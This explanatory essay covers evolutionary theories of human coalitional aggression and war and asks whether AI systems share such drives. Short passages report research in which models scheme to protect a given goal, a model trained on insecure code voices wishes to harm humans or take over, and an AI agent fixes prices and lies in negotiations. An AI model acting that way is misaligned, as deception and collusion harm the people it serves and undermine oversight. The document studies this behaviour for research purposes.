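# Human coalitional aggression and whether AI systems share it

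## The question and the concepts it needs

Coalitional aggression is joint attack by members of one group on another group or its members, as in village raids, gang fights and wars. Many evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, hold that humans inherit mental mechanisms for this kind of fighting and for competing over rank. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such ancestry, and some writers infer that they should be more peaceful than people. Early versions of this argument appear in Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) and in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in Scientific American. Heylighen (2026) gives a fuller version in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that organisms had to compete for resources, and so evolved an urge to acquire them and keep rivals away from them. In his account,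 pecking orders, the pursuit of wealth and status, and wars all result from that urge, whereas the people who build and use AI select it for usefulness.

In steps, the inference runs as follows:

1. Humans fight in groups partly because natural selection gave them drives that lead to it.
2. AI systems did not evolve as humans did.
3. So AI systems lack those drives.
4. So AI systems will be less prone to conflict than humans are.

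Step 3 often goes unstated, though much of the dispute is about it. Critics who think that language models pick up human motives from human text object to this step, because a system that doesn't share our ancestry can still learn from what humans wrote. Others accept step 3 but object to step 4, because two agents that want the same thing can fight over it without any desire for fighting itself. A third group objects to step 2. Developers keep and copy the AI systems that do well, which is a kind of selection, and these critics expect that enough competition would favour aggressive systems.

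Step 1 is also open to doubt. The review *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers* treats it as unknown whether humans evolved psychological adaptations specifically for war. Step 4 compares AI agents with people, so an experiment in which AI agents fight refutes it only if people in the same position would have fought less.

### Coalitions and status

A coalition is several individuals acting together against others for a shared gain. Sellers who agree to keep prices high form a coalition against their customers, so a coalition need not be violent. The theory that ties coalitions to war goes back to a 1988 conference paper by Tooby and Cosmides, *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, which was not published in a journal until 2025, according to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Coalitional Psychology* page. Their starting point is that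 war, unlike a fight between two individuals, requires a great deal of cooperation. Each side has to assemble, act together and stay together while its members face injury or death.

Tooby and Cosmides proposed that humans have specialised mental programs for coalitional aggression, a *coalitional psychology* that governs cooperation within coalitions and conflict between them. Such programs would have to track who is taking part, who is shirking, how likely victory is and who gets what afterwards. They called the rules on shared risk and shared spoils the "risk contract". They thought the theory might help explain attitudes to cowards and draft evaders, the behaviour of mobs, and the rush to join a winning side. Much of what the theory ascribes to humans is therefore an ability to cooperate, which makes organised aggression possible.

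Status competition is rivalry between individuals for rank, which brings first claim on food or mates or, among humans, wealth and deference. It can happen within one group, with no outside enemy, and an individual can pursue rank alone. It is easy to confuse with coalitional aggression because leaders often seek rank through war. Pinker's complaint that people project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines is about status and dominance. Evidence that a model does not seek dominance would not settle whether a thousand copies of it would side with each other against outsiders.

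### Why a trait exists and how it works

Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*).

The human liking for sweet food has both an ultimate and a proximate explanation. The ultimate explanation is that ripe fruit supplied energy when energy was scarce, so ancestors who sought it out left more descendants. The proximate explanation describes taste receptors on the tongue and a reward response in the brain. Diet drinks show the difference between the two. They taste sweet but supply almost no energy, and people buy them anyway because they want sweetness for itself, not as a means to survive.

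The same holds for war. Tooby and Cosmides's ultimate explanation is that members of winning coalitions gained resources that helped them reproduce more, but hardly anyone enlists for that reason. The proximate causes might be loyalty, anger at shirkers, or confidence from seeing many allies close by. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this confidence misfires in modern crowds, much as the sweet tooth does with the diet drink. When people lived in small bands, having hundreds of allies nearly always meant victory, so a crowd of thousands may feel invincible even when it isn't.

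Steps 1 and 2 of the inference concern history, while step 3 concerns mechanism, so getting from the first two to the third needs a separate argument. A missing history rules out one way a mechanism could have arisen, but a different history might still produce something that works similarly. Heylighen sees this gap and tries to fill it by describing the selection that AI did undergo, arguing that users reward systems that please them, which should make the systems submissive, even sycophantic. This is a better argument than merely observing that machines never lived on the savannah, and it can be tested.

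### Telling a drive from an act

A drive is a lasting motive that shapes behaviour across many situations. An attack is a single act, and it can come from a drive, an order, a calculation or a misunderstanding. If researchers tell a language model that it commands an army and must win at any cost, and it bombs a city in the simulation, the result shows that the model can produce the act under that prompt. It shows very little about what the model would do under a different one.

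*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes propensity, the tendency to attempt something, from capability, the ability to do it. The paper examines research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want. In one experiment it discusses, researchers gave models a goal, told them that "nothing else matters", and then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. The models sometimes took unethical steps to protect the goal, but a good part of their motive came from the prompt.

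Summerfield and colleagues compare this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers treated such anecdotes as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly cueing the signs. Researchers studying AI aggression should likewise ask each time what more ordinary explanation would produce the same behaviour.

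To count as evidence of a drive, a behavior must at a minimum persist across prompts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a check for such persistence in 30 models, which chose between short-term and long-term options. Several model families often reversed their choice when the two options swapped places in the prompt, most severely at horizons of one to five years. Similarly, if an agent attacks the blue team only when the prompt lists that team second, the attacks depend on the order of the list and are not evidence of hostility toward the blue team.

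Willingness to give something up is stronger evidence. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, even at the same length of output. It is uncertain whether longer output is a burden to a model, and Wang and colleagues present length only as the best stand-in for effort they had. They also describe an earlier game, designed by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, that imposes a harsher penalty, such as shutdown, on a player that earns the maximum number of points. A comparable test for aggression would let an agent give up resources it had reason to keep to hurt a rival, with nothing to gain from it later. An agent that kept doing so would be showing spite, which means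 valuing another's loss for its own sake.

A drive should also carry over to settings that nobody prepared the agent for. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wrote a message in which a user announces a coin flip. If it lands heads, the model will work out a dice probability; if it lands tails, the model will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue the *user's* text instead of replying as it usually does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held over 50 variants, including ones that swapped the two outcomes, while the same model before its later training put the odds near even. That training had instilled a preference for harmless work, which showed up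 outside the role it was meant for. The same design would work equally well for testing hostility towards a group.

An agent that met all these conditions would have a stable disposition, wherever that disposition came from. Wang and colleagues argue that several of the preferences they found have no obvious source in training objectives, but they had no access to the models' earlier versions and so could not trace where the preferences came from. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) warns that because developers train language models to mimic human behaviour, text that looks like the pursuit of a goal is weak evidence of a goal, and researchers should look for a matching state inside the model. Heylighen allows that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but thinks these lack the persistence and force of biological values outside exchanges with users. The coin-flip result counts somewhat against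 that view, though a bias in predicted text is very different from a craving for status.

### How a language-model agent is made

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language-model agents, which combine a model trained on text with software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build them. A human-like motive could enter at more than one of these stages.

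In **pretraining**, the first stage, developers train a model to predict what comes next in an immense body of text, most of it written by humans. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a *base model*. To predict text about people, the model has to learn how people behave. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David protects his own ambitions by giving her a lukewarm reference. The continuation accurately depicts a small act of status competition, a pattern that later training could draw on, though nothing in it suggests that the model itself wanted the job.

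**Post-training** turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies, reward answers that human raters prefer, and reward correct solutions in areas like mathematics and programming. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can portray. If so, dangerous motives in an AI system should resemble familiar human ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The effects of post-training can also spread further than developers intend. Marks and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express desires to harm humans or take over the world.

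Marks and colleagues allow that an AI system could have motives that belong to none of its personas. A system that developers reward for holding users' attention might learn to switch to whichever persona keeps a given user talking, and so pursue engagement even if none of its personas cares about it. They also point out that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, without copying human games. Reward for beating opponents can therefore produce competitive behaviour that was not learned from human text, which matters for the argument that competition selects for aggression.

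During **deployment**, developers connect the model to a memory, a web browser and other software, users give it goals in ordinary language, and it may deal with other agents. Conflict can arise at this stage without any change to the model, because its goal comes from one user and a rival agent may be working for another. Deployment is also where AI has moved furthest from the systems that early optimists had in mind. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015), a founder of the coalitional theory, wrote that we project "primate dominance dramas" onto AI. But the AI Tooby described was only trivially motivated and could do little more than run a refinery or switch off a furnace. Tooby thought it would be insane to turn such systems into motivated intelligences able to act. Present-day agents can plainly act, so the remaining question is what motives they have, if any.

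### What "AI conflict" covers

Some AI conflict is between AI agents, typically ones that serve different owners. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) predicts that agents even moderately faithful to their owners will reproduce the mix of cooperation and competition found in human societies, perhaps faster and on a larger scale. This argument does not rely on drives. AI agents can also form coalitions. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. By fixing prices, the sellers formed a coalition against buyers, but this was not coalitional aggression because they did not attack anyone.

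Most of the writers quoted above set out to discuss conflict between AI systems and humans. Such conflict ranges from a single system sabotaging its developer to the takeover scenarios that Pinker and Heylighen reject. Marks and colleagues raise a possibility near the milder end, that a model might portray its Assistant as a worker whom humans have mistreated and act out the resentment a person in that position would feel.

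The inference applies least to conflict between states that rely on AI advice, because the people who decide on war still have whatever drives evolution gave them. Tooby and Cosmides argue that willingness to fight depends heavily on the perceived chance of winning. An adviser with no drives at all could help start a war by overstating that chance, or help prevent one by understating it. The bargaining theory of war, which seeks to explain why states fight when some peaceful division would leave both better off, applies whether a general or a machine made the mistaken estimate. In 2015, Tooby himself worried about humans driven by "predatory programs for dominance" and armed with ever better tools.

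## How natural selection could favour fighting in groups

In 1988, Tooby and Cosmides found only two vertebrate species known to wage war, humans and common chimpanzees, with bonobos and dolphins as possible additions. They counted only fights between coalitions of more than four males. In both known species, one side regularly chooses to attack, and human groups often glorify doing so. This is puzzling, since an animal that dies on a raid leaves no further offspring, and natural selection should therefore weed out any taste for raiding.

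The rarity of war is also a puzzle. A single male elephant seal can hold a group of females against many rivals. Several of those rivals together could presumably beat him and father pups they would otherwise never have, but they don't team up. Tooby and Cosmides thought they lacked the cognitive abilities to do so. Joint attack benefits each animal only if it can tell who is contributing and keep those who aren't from sharing in the gains. This is hard with one partner, though baboons manage it, and much harder with five. The species that do wage war are among the most intelligent social animals, which fits this explanation. However, it doesn't explain why a male would want to join an attack in which he might well die.

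### The risk contract

Tooby and Cosmides answered with the risk contract, the rules by which a coalition shares risks and rewards. They argued that selection will favour joining an attack, even one that kills many of the attackers, under four conditions. The coalition must be sure of winning, deaths must fall at random among its members, the survivors must divide the gains fairly, and no resource that helps members reproduce may go to waste when one of them dies. For a coalition to last, each member's reward has to match the risk they took and their contribution to success. Members also have to punish cheats, since otherwise each would do best to stay at home and still claim a share.

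They made this argument in words. *War. What is it good for?*, an essay by a former student of theirs, puts it into a little algebra. The essay describes a lottery between two teams. Every player first rolls a die, and anyone who rolls a one is out. A coin toss then decides which team wins, and the surviving players on that team split the prize equally.

Call the team's chance of winning p, the prize K, the number of players on the team T and each player's chance of elimination d. To collect anything, a player must survive, which has probability 1 − d, and the team must win, which has probability p. About T(1 − d) members of the team survive, so each survivor's share of the prize is K / [T(1 − d)]. A player's expected payoff on entering is therefore:

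p × (1 − d) × K / [T(1 − d)] = pK / T

The death rate doesn't change a player's average payoff. Suppose a team of 100 has an even chance of winning a prize of 1,000. If nobody dies, each player has a 0.5 chance of receiving 10, for an average payoff of 5. If a fifth of the team dies, each player has only a 0.4 chance of living to collect, but the 80 survivors would get 12.5 each, so the average payoff is still 5. A higher death rate lowers each player's chance of collecting by the same factor that it raises each survivor's share. Cosmides later recalled the "shock and wonder" on Tooby's face when he grasped this. Selection acts on the average result of a disposition over many lives, so a willingness to join such attacks could spread even though it killed many of those who had it.

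The cancellation depends on everyone facing the same risk. The essay doesn't work through unequal risks, but the same algebra covers them. Suppose the average risk on the team is still 0.2, but one man in the front rank has a risk of 0.5. His expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 × 12.5, or about 3.1. A man who hangs back and runs no risk expects 6.25, which is why shirking is tempting. For someone facing certain death, the payoff is zero, however large the prize. Tooby and Cosmides used this case to explain rout. If the enemy can make death look certain to part of a coalition, those members have nothing to gain by staying (leaving aside any benefit to their relatives), and panic should follow.

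How the prize is split matters just as much. In most species a dominant animal takes what it wants after a fight, so the essay argues that its subordinates should decline to join in. Pirate crews dealt with this problem by agreeing on shares before a raid and punishing, often with death, anyone who hid loot or held back in combat. Equal shares don't suit every coalition, though. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, modelled three animals of unequal strength competing for a fixed benefit. When allies split the gains equally, the two weaker animals never joined forces against the strongest, because the strongest was the most reliable partner. They joined forces against it only when allies divided the gains by strength, because a weaker partner then claimed less.

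### What makes the risk random

Deaths in a fight are not obviously random. Tooby and Cosmides (2010), in *Groups in Mind*, argue that weapons did much to make them so. Elephant seals wear each other down slowly, so a seal that is losing has time to pull out. It also has good reason to, because once injured it would be too weak to make its ally share the winnings. Since this holds for both allies, the alliance breaks down. This is a second reason why elephant seals fight alone, and it does not depend on their intelligence. A spear or an arrow, by contrast, injures a man before he can withdraw, so nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect that projectile weapons, by themselves, made warfare more intense.

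### What a fighter already has

The lottery leaves out the children a man might have had if he had stayed at home instead of dying on a raid. Once they are counted, the death rate no longer cancels out. Suppose the prospect of having these children is worth 10 to each man, and the expected prize from raiding is 5. At a death rate of 0.2, he loses 2 on average and still comes out ahead by raiding. At a death rate of 0.6, he loses 6 on average and should stay at home.

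Tooby and Cosmides reply that the survivors gain the dead men's reproductive prospects, because the women who would have had children with those men have them with other men in the group. In the example, 100 men start with prospects totalling 1,000, or 10 each. If 60 die, the remaining 40 have 25 each, and a 0.4 chance of 25 still averages 10. In the extreme case they describe, the world holds only two coalitions and fathers do nothing for their children. All but one of the winning men could then die without lowering the winners' average, as long as all the losers died too.

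By the same reasoning, Tooby and Cosmides expected women to be much less eager for war than men. When a woman dies, the group loses the children she would have borne, because other women cannot simply bear them in her place. A coalition of women would therefore lose offspring in proportion to the number of women killed.

Reallocation is the weakest part of the argument, because human fathers often do a great deal for their children. Tooby and Cosmides answer that male hunter-gatherers seem to have produced only about as much as they ate, so a group could often manage without some of them. If that is right, war may be most advantageous when food is plentiful, the opposite of what one would expect if hunger drove people to fight. They also concede that a coalition that wins but loses many men may end up smaller than its neighbours and become the next victim.

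The lottery also leaves out the harm of defeat. Its losers merely gain nothing, whereas the losers of a real war may forfeit what they already had. An even chance of victory can therefore be worth taking in the lottery but not in war, which is why Tooby and Cosmides required near-certain victory. They thought our ancestors often had it, because the larger side would nearly always win a fight between small bands. They drew the unpleasant conclusion that persecuting a local minority is a relatively safe way to gain at others' expense.

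### Who enforces the contract

In the worked example, the man who hung back did better than anyone who fought. A coalition can't survive many such men. Its members could deny them a share of the spoils, but the coalition would then lose fighters when it needs numbers most. Tooby and Cosmides expected coalitions under heavy competition to force people to take part instead, and they cite the widespread persecution of pacifists and people who avoid conscription.

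Punishing free riders takes effort and carries risk, which creates another free-rider problem. Members who leave the punishing to others avoid the effort and risk but still benefit from a disciplined coalition, so selection should eliminate the urge to punish. Requiring members to punish those who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because that punishment also takes effort and carries risk. In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture and genes evolve together, considered the problem so serious that they doubted natural selection could produce coalitions of more than a few individuals. They preferred to explain large coalitions by culture.

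Tooby and Cosmides thought ordinary selection on individuals was enough, and they offered three solutions, which can work together. One is that members benefit unequally. Someone with many relatives in the coalition gains more from its success than someone with none, and may gain enough to make it worthwhile to keep others in line. They cite the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who found that village headmen among the Yanomamö of the Amazon always led the largest descent group, and that such leaders decided whether to avenge killings.

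Threats also make enforcement easy. A threat takes almost no effort if nobody defies it, so one person with a single bullet can order a crowd about as long as no order is bad enough to be worth the risk of resisting. This limits what an enforcer can demand. In the villages Chagnon studied, nobody tried to make a man attack a village where he had close kin. The remaining solution is delegation, in which those with most to gain pressure others into doing the enforcing. As an example, Tooby and Cosmides say that sergeants work harder than generals.

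A later paper, *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, proposes that humans can agree in advance on a victim within their own group, whereas chimpanzees cannot share such a plan and so cannot systematically punish antisocial members. Agreeing on a target beforehand presumably lets a group punish at little risk to each punisher, which would reduce the disadvantage of punishing that worried Boyd and Richerson.

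These arguments make it plausible that enforcing the contract benefited somebody, but they give less support to the idea that people inherit a specialised program for enforcing it. A headman who profits from raids could threaten shirkers out of calculation or because it is the custom, and the 1988 paper left a full analysis of enforcement to later work. Tooby and Cosmides did make one prediction specific enough to test, which is that people should condemn a man who shirks defence more than one who shirks attack. Their reason was that a successful defence benefits everyone in a village, including those who hid, whereas the gains from a raid can go to the raiders alone. Lopez (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War*, asked people about both kinds of conflict in two survey experiments and found that their willingness to fight and their feelings about others depended heavily on which kind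 it was.

Even willing members have to act at the same time and against the same target. Tooby and Cosmides consider this coordination problem harder to solve than shirking, because people could cooperate on countless projects and each would prefer a different one. They suggest that shared emotion does much to solve it. People who witness an event together and see each other's anger have good reason to think that others will join them if they act. When an outsider harms a member of the group, a coalition can therefore form quickly, and on this view a false report of an attack could have almost the same effect as a real one.

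### Anger, hate and glory

In *Groups in Mind*, Tooby and Cosmides also try to identify the motives behind aggression, beginning with individuals. Their account depends on what they call the welfare trade-off ratio, the weight a person gives to somebody else's welfare compared with their own. *A neurocomputational variable on welfare tradeoffs explains the function and form of online aggression* states that a person will take a benefit at someone else's expense if its value to them is greater than the ratio times the other person's loss. Suppose the last seat on a bus is worth 3 to Ana and 4 to Ben. If Ana's ratio towards Ben is 0.5, she weighs 3 against 2 and sits down. If it is 1, she weighs 3 against 4 and leaves him the seat.

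On this theory, anger is a way of bargaining for a higher ratio. By getting angry, Ben warns Ana that he will hurt her or withdraw some benefit unless she gives his interests more weight. The warning should work only if she would lose more that way than by treating him better. The theory therefore predicts that people with more power to hurt or help others get angry more easily and feel entitled to more. Tooby and Cosmides call the power to hurt *formidability*.

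Aaron Sell and colleagues, who developed the theory with them, tested it on American students. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarises the findings. Men with more upper-body strength were more prone to anger, had fought more, felt more entitled and had more faith in both personal and political aggression. The political result is the most interesting, because one man's strength makes no difference to whether his country wins a modern war. The result fits a mechanism that evolved when wars were small, but men who admire toughness may also both spend more time in the gym and view war more favourably. The theory's predictions about what provokes anger have held up well. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* reports a replication, using short written scenarios, that confirmed every prediction it retested.

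Hate has a different purpose from anger. Tooby and Cosmides propose that it arises when someone's continued existence steadily harms a person more than it benefits them, so that the person would do better if the other were dead or gone. Better treatment from the other side should settle a quarrel that comes from anger, but may do nothing to settle one that comes from hate. With hate, the ratio can fall below zero. At −0.5, Ana would give up 1 out of spite to make Ben lose 4, because she would value his loss at 2. Tooby and Cosmides think people also have a negative ratio towards free riders in their own coalition, which would help to explain why anyone punishes them.

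Tooby and Cosmides argue that these private emotions can contribute to war because humans came to think of a group as if it were one person, with intentions, a rank and a reputation. They call this a useful delusion, since groups do sometimes act together. It allows people to be angry at a village or hate a nation, including members who have done nothing. Scarcity can also turn these feelings against members of one's own group. Tooby and Cosmides compare a group that runs short of food to a game of musical chairs, in which the best-connected members join forces to push out those with the fewest allies. To do so they must already know who would side with whom, and Tooby and Cosmides hold that the mind keeps track of alliances for such purposes.

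Status gives even a man who could safely stay at home a reason to fight. Communities usually punish killing within the group and praise the killing of enemies, so a raid lets men show strength and courage in front of their rivals at home without having to fight them. Those who do well can expect others to back down in later disputes, while those who stay behind risk looking weak. Tooby and Cosmides interpret "glory" and "honour" as names for this public display of formidability. On this account, a man may join a raid chiefly to raise his standing within his own group.

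### The male warrior hypothesis

The *male warrior hypothesis* combines ideas about status, reproduction and sex differences. ProSocial World's *Of Chimps and Men* (2012) summarises a version by Melissa McDonald, Carlos Navarrete and Mark Van Vugt. In this version, men could gain more offspring from a successful war than women could, with less to lose, so they should have evolved to cooperate more closely with their own side when a rival group appears. Men from other groups should also provoke more suspicion than women from those groups.

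Belinchón, Polo and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation*, tested part of this on 246 young men in Chile. The men played in groups of six. Each had 5,000 pesos and could put any amount into a common pot, and if the pot passed 18,000 pesos, everyone in the group received a bonus. About half believed they were racing a group from another university, though no such group existed. In the first round, those who believed they had a rival gave about 3,640 pesos on average, compared with about 3,300 among those with no rival. The researchers then told each group it had won or lost, regardless of how it had actually done, and ran a second round.

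In groups with a rival, both winners and losers gave more the second time, which Belinchón and colleagues attribute to defending or regaining status. But losers without a rival increased their contributions the most, from 3,185 to 3,719 pesos, although the researchers had predicted a fall. Losing seems to be enough to make men try harder. Winners gave more only when they had a rival, and their increase was 137 pesos. Because no women took part, the experiment can't show that the effect is specific to men.

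An experiment published in 2025 did compare the sexes. Pairs of people played economic games over how to divide resources. In each pair, one player had allies beside them, while the other sat alone with their allies in the next room. According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology (CEP), men with allies beside them made more self-favouring choices than men who sat alone, while women favoured themselves whether or not their allies were present. Tooby and Cosmides, who were among the experimenters, had predicted the result for men based on their 1988 paper.

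*Why war is a man's game* presents a model in which all-male warfare evolves even when the sexes do not differ in strength or in the costs and benefits of fighting. The model requires only that people compete for offspring with members of their own sex. The usual explanation for why men do the fighting may therefore be more complicated than necessary. If so, the fact that most warriors are men is weak evidence for a specifically male psychology of war.

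### Killing when it is safe

The risk contract is meant to explain why individuals accept danger, but a rival hypothesis starts from attacks that involve almost no danger. Wrangham (1999), in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, set out the *imbalance-of-power hypothesis* to explain why only a few species, among them chimpanzees, wolves and humans, regularly kill adults of neighbouring groups. It requires groups to defend territories and keep splitting into parties of varying size. A large party will then sometimes come across a lone neighbour and can kill him with little risk. Each killing weakens the neighbouring group and makes the killers' group more likely to win later contests over land, food or females.

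If almost no attacker gets hurt, there is no danger to share out and little reason to shirk, so a coalition of this kind hardly needs a contract for sharing risk. Its members may need only hostility to outsiders and the ability to judge when their own side has overwhelming numbers.

Humans ambush stragglers, but they also fight battles between evenly matched sides, which the imbalance-of-power hypothesis does not predict. *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers*, by Wrangham and Luke Glowacki, gives a cultural explanation. If selection made humans and chimpanzees equally cautious, any extra risk that humans run must come from social rewards, punishment and coercion. On this account, people should fight much as chimpanzees do where such institutions are weak. The risk contract shows how selection could favour dangerous fighting, so ProSocial World suggests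 that the puzzle might instead be why chimpanzees avoid it.

Both theories could explain a raid on a sleeping camp without much difficulty. It would be hard to explain by culture alone why men would fight a battle between equal forces if nobody would reward them for fighting or punish them for leaving. Tooby and Cosmides would also have trouble explaining such a battle, since they argue that fighters want near-certain victory.

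### Fighting at a loss

In Tooby and Cosmides's account, fighters come out ahead on average. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked whether selection could also favour people who fight at a loss to themselves. They simulated 20 groups, each with 26 members of breeding age. Every individual was either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant, which made four types. Only parochial altruists fought, because a fighter had to be both hostile to outsiders and willing to risk death for the group.

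In peacetime, altruism and parochialism were both disadvantages. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 for the whole group, so the altruist's own share was less than 0.001. When two groups met peacefully, tolerant members gained from dealing with tolerant outsiders, while parochial members gained nothing.

War could reverse this. A hostile meeting was more likely to become a war the more the two groups differed in their proportion of fighters, because evenly matched groups tend to avoid battle. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides died. If the side with more fighters won, it also killed some of the losing group, and its offspring took the empty places. Choi and Bowles let a quarter of each generation move to a randomly chosen group and paired parents at random, so fighters could not prosper just by living among relatives.

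The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 15% were altruists and about 15% were parochial, and few people were both. In the warlike one, each trait had spread to about 85%, and parochial altruists made up two-thirds of the population. Neither trait could spread alone, because altruists lost out to selfish members of their own group and parochial people gave up the gains from peaceful contact with other groups, but the two traits together helped groups win wars. Shifts between the two conditions were rare and abrupt, and could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

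In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the warlike condition persisted even though war killed only 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate they took from archaeology and ethnography. War was most common when between 40% and 70% of people were parochial altruists, and it became rarer above that level because most groups were equally strong. Larger groups and more migration also reduced war by making groups more alike.

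Each parochial altruist would have had more offspring by switching to another type, even though the switch would have made the group more likely to lose. The trait survived because groups with many fighters defeated and replaced groups with few. Tooby and Cosmides had tried to explain fighting in groups without selection between groups. The two theories also predict different behaviour. A fighter under the risk contract should leave when the odds turn against him in particular, whereas a parochial altruist might stay and die.

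Choi and Bowles wrote that they knew of no evidence that genes for either trait exist, and that teaching and other socialisation can redirect or override human parochialism. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* reports mixed evidence on whether altruism and hostility go together in real people, in both small-scale and industrial societies. In the simulation, the two traits start out separate, and an agent could strongly favour its own group without being hostile to outsiders.

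### What to look for

Most of the mechanisms in these theories could exist without the others, so an AI system might have some of them and lack the rest. Each ought to leave a mark on behaviour:

- Mapping alliances: the agent works out who will side with whom from small signs, such as sharing or avoidance, and revises its view when loyalties change.
- Treating groups as single agents: after one member harms it, the agent retaliates against others who had no part in the harm.
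- Judging relative strength: it claims more, or attacks more readily, when it has more allies at hand than its opponent does.
- Responding to how risk is spread: it accepts a high average danger but withdraws when the danger falls mainly on itself.
- Policing contributions: it pays to punish members who take a share without helping, and perhaps also those who fail to punish.
- Insisting on a fair division: it refuses to join an attack if one member will keep the gains.
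- Coordinating around an outrage: several agents converge on a target after learning of the same injury, without an order to do so.
- Bargaining through anger: it makes threats and drops them once it gets better treatment.
- Hate: it goes on harming a rival after the rival has conceded, even at a cost to itself.
- Seeking rank through combat: it fights harder when members of its own group are watching.
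- Excluding the weakly connected: when resources run short, it combines with others to push out members who have few allies.
- Opportunistic killing: it attacks isolated outsiders without provocation when its side has overwhelming numbers.
- Parochial altruism: it accepts a loss that it will never recover in order to help its own group against another.

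## How far the evidence supports an evolved psychology of war

Tooby and Cosmides, Wrangham, and Choi and Bowles explain how natural selection could have favoured fighting in groups. To find out whether it did so among human ancestors, researchers have studied wild apes, old skeletons, accounts of hunter-gatherers and laboratory games.

The evidence has three main interpretations. The first is that humans inherit a specific adaptation for war, a set of mental mechanisms like the coalitional psychology that Tooby and Cosmides proposed. The second is that coalitional aggression is a conditional strategy, which clever social animals use only when a joint attack would benefit them. The third is that war is a cultural practice, which people learn from each other as they learn farming. The difference matters for AI because a machine could acquire some of these and not others.

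### What the Ngogo chimpanzees gained by killing

The best evidence that killing neighbours can benefit the attackers comes from Ngogo, a chimpanzee community in Kibale National Park, Uganda. Between 1998 and 2008, its members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them from an area to the north-east. In 2009 the community expanded into that area, adding 6.4 square kilometres (22%) to its territory. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared births and infant deaths before and after the expansion.

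Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. Because the number and ages of the females had also changed, Wood and colleagues estimated a female's yearly chance of giving birth, which was 2.3 times as high after the expansion. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. A female who lived to 50 under the later conditions could expect to have 7.4 offspring that survived to age three, compared with 2.2 under the earlier conditions. Males did nearly all the killing, and they benefited too, because males of the community fathered all the infants.

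Wood and colleagues checked other explanations. A mother who loses an infant usually conceives again sooner, so infant deaths can raise the birth rate, but here births rose while infant deaths fell. More fruit could also have helped, but the share of trees in fruit was no higher in the 36 months after the expansion than in the 36 months before.

This is still one expansion by one community, with no comparable community that didn't expand. Infant survival would have improved even without the expansion if disease or some other hardship happened to ease around 2009, or if the preceding years were unusually bad by chance. The estimates are also imprecise. The risk of infant death before the expansion could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 21.5 times the risk afterward.

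This result does not show that natural selection favored an inclination to raid, either. For such an inclination to spread, males who join raids must leave more offspring than males who hang back. Wood and colleagues measured the gain to the whole community, which the males who hung back presumably shared. The risk contract is a proposed solution to this free-rider problem. The result also cannot distinguish an inherited inclination from a learned one, because chimpanzees that learned to raid by following their elders would gain just as much land.

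### Killing former companions

The same community, which by then had about 200 members, later split in two. For two decades its members had moved freely between a Western and a Central cluster. In June 2015 the anthropologist Aaron Sandel watched a Western party go quiet when they heard Central chimpanzees nearby. The Western party then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. According to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, nobody at Ngogo had seen anything like it.

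Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, traced the break through 30 years of observations. They built yearly social networks from records of which animals groomed, sat near or travelled with each other, and looked for when the pattern changed. *Data from: Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026) covers 219 animals and describes an abrupt shift in 2015. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports that patrols of the new border, mostly by Western chimpanzees, began in 2016.

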